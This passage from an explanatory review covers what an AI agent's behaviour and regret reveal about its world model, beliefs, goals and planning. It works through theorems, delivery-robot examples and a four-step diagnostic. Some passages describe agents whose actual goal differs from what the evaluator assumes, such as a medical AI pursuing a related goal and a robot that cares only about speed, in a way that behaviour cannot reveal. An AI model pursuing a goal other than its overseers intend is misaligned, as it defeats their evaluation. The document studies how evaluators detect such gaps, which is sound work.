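The theorem's requirements for the agent are demanding, since few real tests cover every intervention on every relevant variable. The theorem also excludes changes that introduce new variables, so low regret doesn't show that the robot knows about a variable missing from the tests, such as ice. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks in which the agent's actions change the environment, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites a later paper on such tasks.

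### Low regret across many goals

The evaluator can also keep the environment the same and vary the agent's goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible accidents such as falling into the canal. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

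Suppose a robot pushes a swing door that opens on 70% of attempts. The evaluator gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, and then have the door open at most k times in 100 attempts
- turn right first, and then have the door open more than k times in 100 attempts

The turn commits the robot to a prediction but doesn't affect the door. An optimal robot turns right if k is below 70 and left otherwise. By asking about different values of k, the evaluator can find where the robot switches from right to left and estimate the door's probability as 70/100.

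For an agent that doesn't choose at random, the error in the estimate of a transition probability p is at most

√[2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))]

For the door, this gives the following bounds:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 10,001 | 0.0065 | 0.0092 | 0.0205 |

If the limit on an agent's failure rate holds for very long goals, even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned the probabilities accurately. Errors about rare events are harder to detect. Suppose a door jams on 1% of attempts, and a robot that thinks it never jams must bet on whether it will jam at least once in a given number of attempts. For up to 68 attempts, the robot makes the best choice, because the door is more likely than not to work every time. With 100 attempts, the chance of no jam is 37%. The robot would still bet on no jam,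 and its chance of success would be 42% lower than if it bet on a jam.

An evaluator can learn even less from goals that concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for such goals, no procedure can recover any information about the size of a transition probability from its policy. The delivery robot's decisions also last one step, but the evaluator can measure the robot's belief against the covered route's known reward.

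In the experiment, the environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from random behaviour. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

Success across goals requires less causal knowledge than success across shifts. Transition probabilities usually don't show whether rain causes puddles or the reverse when both occur in the same time step. Richens and colleagues also stress that finding the information in a world model within the policy doesn't prove that the agent uses a model to plan.

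### Random choices, average scores and hidden states

Many agents choose partly at random. An agent that picks left or right by coin toss has at least half the best possible chance of success on every either-or goal, but its choices reveal nothing about its model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore requires the failure rate to be below 50%. For the swing door, with 100 attempts and a failure rate of 20%, the error is at most 0.081.

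Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose an optimal robot would rather bet on the door opening three times in a row than on it staying shut once, but would not bet on four in a row over the same alternative. If p is the probability that the door opens, then p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1 − p, so these two choices alone show that p is between 0.68 and 0.72. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

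Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret. Suppose the better of two bets succeeds with probability ½ + m, the other with probability ½ − m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. Its regret, as a share of the best success rate, is then

4mw / (1 + 2m)

If the better bet has a 70% chance of success, a regret of 0.1 means that the agent picks the worse bet 17.5% of the time. If the better bet has a 51% chance, an agent that always picks the worse one has a regret of only 0.04. Evaluators therefore learn little from bets that are nearly even.

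In Nayebi's bound, the part of the error that comes from regret doesn't shrink as goals get longer. The theorem also bounds only the average error over all transitions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so an average error of 0.001 would allow two of them to be completely wrong. Averaging also hid the robot's failure on rainy days.

The two papers reach different conclusions about agents that can't see the full state because their goals differ. Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities are still recoverable, even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals in this proof refer to the real states, so the agent has to know the probabilities to make its first choice, although it may later achieve a goal without noticing. Nayebi argues that low regret need not reveal the hidden dynamics. The tests in that paper concern only what the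 agent will observe. To have low regret on them, the agent must remember enough to separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions, but only for predictions that the evaluator tests.

The tests based on observations seem more useful for detecting unawareness than those based on goals, because a robot unaware of rain cannot understand a goal such as "make ten deliveries on dry days."

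### Different models behind the same behaviour

An agent can be optimal in one environment while its model gives the wrong answer in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on blood pressure and health in its training environment. It then has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under two models that are indistinguishable during training:

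| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With fixed blood pressure, one model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With fixed blood pressure, other model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

B is the better choice during training under both models, but the models differ on patients who take the other drug. The evaluator can't tell from the AI's behaviour in training which model it has. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the advantage the AI assigns to B for these patients could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

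This range assumes that the AI has the goal the evaluator thinks it has. If the AI instead pursues a related goal, which it counts as achieved at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the relationship between the two goals is unknown, the AI's behaviour in training doesn't narrow the range at all. The same is true if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but the evaluator doesn't know how the AI interprets the change. Tests in several environments narrow the range, provided that the AI predicts correctly in each.

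### Beliefs, goals and planning

When an agent performs badly, the evaluator wants to know what the agent believes about the environment. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can recover these beliefs if the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. In the delivery example, the wet-season robot switches at c = 4, so it acts as if the chance of dry weather were 40%.

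This reading depends on knowing the robot's goal. A robot that correctly put the chance of a dry trip at 70% would also switch at 4 if it counted every wet trip as a loss of 10, because 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The evaluator can tell the two robots apart by informing both that it will rain on 10% of days. If both accept this, the one that had the false belief will switch at 9, and the one that penalizes wet trips will switch at 8.

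The evaluator also has to assume something about how the agent plans. A robot that has the goal of gaining reward and always picks the best action behaves exactly like one that has the goal of losing reward but always picks the worst action for that goal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a more general 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a single set of behavioural data can't reveal both an agent's goal and how it turns goals into actions, even if the evaluator favours the simplest combined explanation.

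Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, usually by assuming a rule for how the agent chooses actions. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), Q is the action's Q-value, and β measures how consistently the agent picks better actions. Skalse and Abate analysed how far the true rule can differ from the assumed one before the inferred goal ranks policies very differently from the real goal. They conclude that even a very mild error in the assumed rule can lead to a very large error in the inferred goal.

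Inferred beliefs can be just as sensitive to β. Suppose the covered route earns 6 and the robot goes outdoors on 73% of days. If β is 1, the robot must value the outdoor route at 7, which corresponds to a 70% chance of dry weather. If β is 0.25, it must value the outdoor route at 10, so it must be certain of dry weather. The evaluator can avoid this problem by finding the reward for the covered route at which the robot takes each route half the time, because that point doesn't depend on β.

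An evaluator who assumes the wrong discount factor can mistake an informed agent for an unaware one. A robot with γ = 0.9 that knows the risk of an accident on the canal road is still right to prefer it to the inland road. An evaluator who scores the robot with γ = 0.99 finds a regret of almost 40 and might conclude that it doesn't know about the risk.

If the evaluator has access to the agent's neural network, a probe, which is a small program trained to read a variable such as the weather from the network's internal activity, may find knowledge that doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that this can work even when an agent has a good model but plans badly. However, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or the probe.

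### Can an agent certify its own representation?

Huang asks how much reward an agent must give up to find out whether its representation is good enough, meaning it has zero representation loss. The agent starts with a finite list of possible environments. For each one, it knows the probability of every observation, the loss from every action and whether its representation would be good enough. It doesn't know which environment it is in, and it never sees its losses. It must eventually give an answer that is wrong with probability at most δ.

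The minimum cost depends on how well each action separates the true environment from those with the opposite answer. Let g(a) be the loss from action a, and d(a, j) the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observations that a produces in the true environment and in environment j. Huang chooses non-negative amounts n(a) of each action to minimise

C = Σ g(a) n(a)

subject to Σ n(a) d(a, j) ≥ 1 for every j with the opposite answer. The expected loss is then at least C times (1 − 2δ) ln((1−δ)/δ). As δ becomes small, the best achievable loss approaches C ln(1/δ), provided that the agent can tell all the environments apart and every observation is possible in each of them.

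Suppose a rain-blind delivery robot could be operating in either of two environments. In the harsh one, the outdoor route earns 0 in the rain, as before. In the mild one, it earns 7 in the rain, so it is always the better route and the robot doesn't need a variable for rain. Customers complain after 30% of outdoor trips in the harsh environment and 10% in the mild one, while complaints about covered trips are equally common in both.

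If the environment is harsh, each outdoor trip has a divergence of 0.154 and loses an average of 1.8 compared with the optimal policy, so C is 1.8/0.154, or about 11.7. To limit its chance of error to 5%, the robot needs at least 17 outdoor trips on average, for a total loss of about 31. If the environment is mild, outdoor trips lose nothing, so the robot can reach an answer with almost no loss.

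If two environments with opposite answers produce the same observations under every action, no amount of testing can settle the question. The agent then needs an outside check. Huang calculates what such a check is worth in a simplified one-off case where both answers are equally likely at the start. If an inadequate representation loses r per period for T periods, the check is worth

½ T r (1 − D)

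where D is the total variation distance between the agent's records under the two answers. With a loss of 1.8 a day for 100 days and records that reveal nothing, the robot should be willing to give up as much as 90 in reward for the check.

An agent unaware of rain could not write the list of environments. Huang's method therefore suits an evaluator, or an agent whose designers have anticipated what its model might lack.

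### Tests that separate the causes

Consider four robots that go outdoors every day. They have the same regret in every condition, 0 on dry days and 6 on rainy ones, but for different reasons:

- The unaware robot has no variable for rain.
- The mistaken robot can see the rain but believes that the outdoor route still earns 8 in it.
- The poor planner has a correct model but fixes its routes a week ahead, using average weather.
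- The hurried robot cares only about speed, and the outdoor route is faster.

The evaluator can tell them apart with four tests, in this order:

1. **Goal.** Offer the robot two trips whose outcomes are certain and fully described, a fast one that earns 5 and a slow one that earns 6. This requires no beliefs about the weather and hardly any planning.
2. **Awareness.** Offer a prize that pays only if it rains, and then one that pays only if it is dry. As in Schipper's account, ignoring both prizes points to unawareness rather than false certainty. If the evaluator can inspect the robot's model, they can simply look for the variable.
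3. **Belief.** On a rainy day, ask for a single immediate choice of route and vary the covered reward to find the switch point. A robot with correct beliefs switches at 0.
4. **Planning.** If the robot passes the first three tests but still goes outdoors in the rain, run a stronger planner on the robot's own model. If the regret disappears, poor planning was the cause.

| Robot | Choice of trip | Prize for rain | Switch point in the rain |
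|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Slow | Ignores it | 7 |
| Mistaken | Slow | Responds | 8 |
| Poor planner | Slow | Responds | 0 |
| Hurried | Fast | Ignores it | Never switches |

The order matters because each test relies on the ones before it. The hurried robot ignores the prize for rain because it doesn't care about rewards, so an evaluator who began with that test would think it was unaware. Similarly, the unaware robot's switch point of 7 would look like a false belief about how much the outdoor route earns in the rain.

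The test of the robot's goal assumes that, when two outcomes are plainly described, the robot can pick the one it prefers. Given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the evaluator has to make some such assumption. A robot may also have several faults at once, so the evaluator should correct the first one they find, then repeat the tests.
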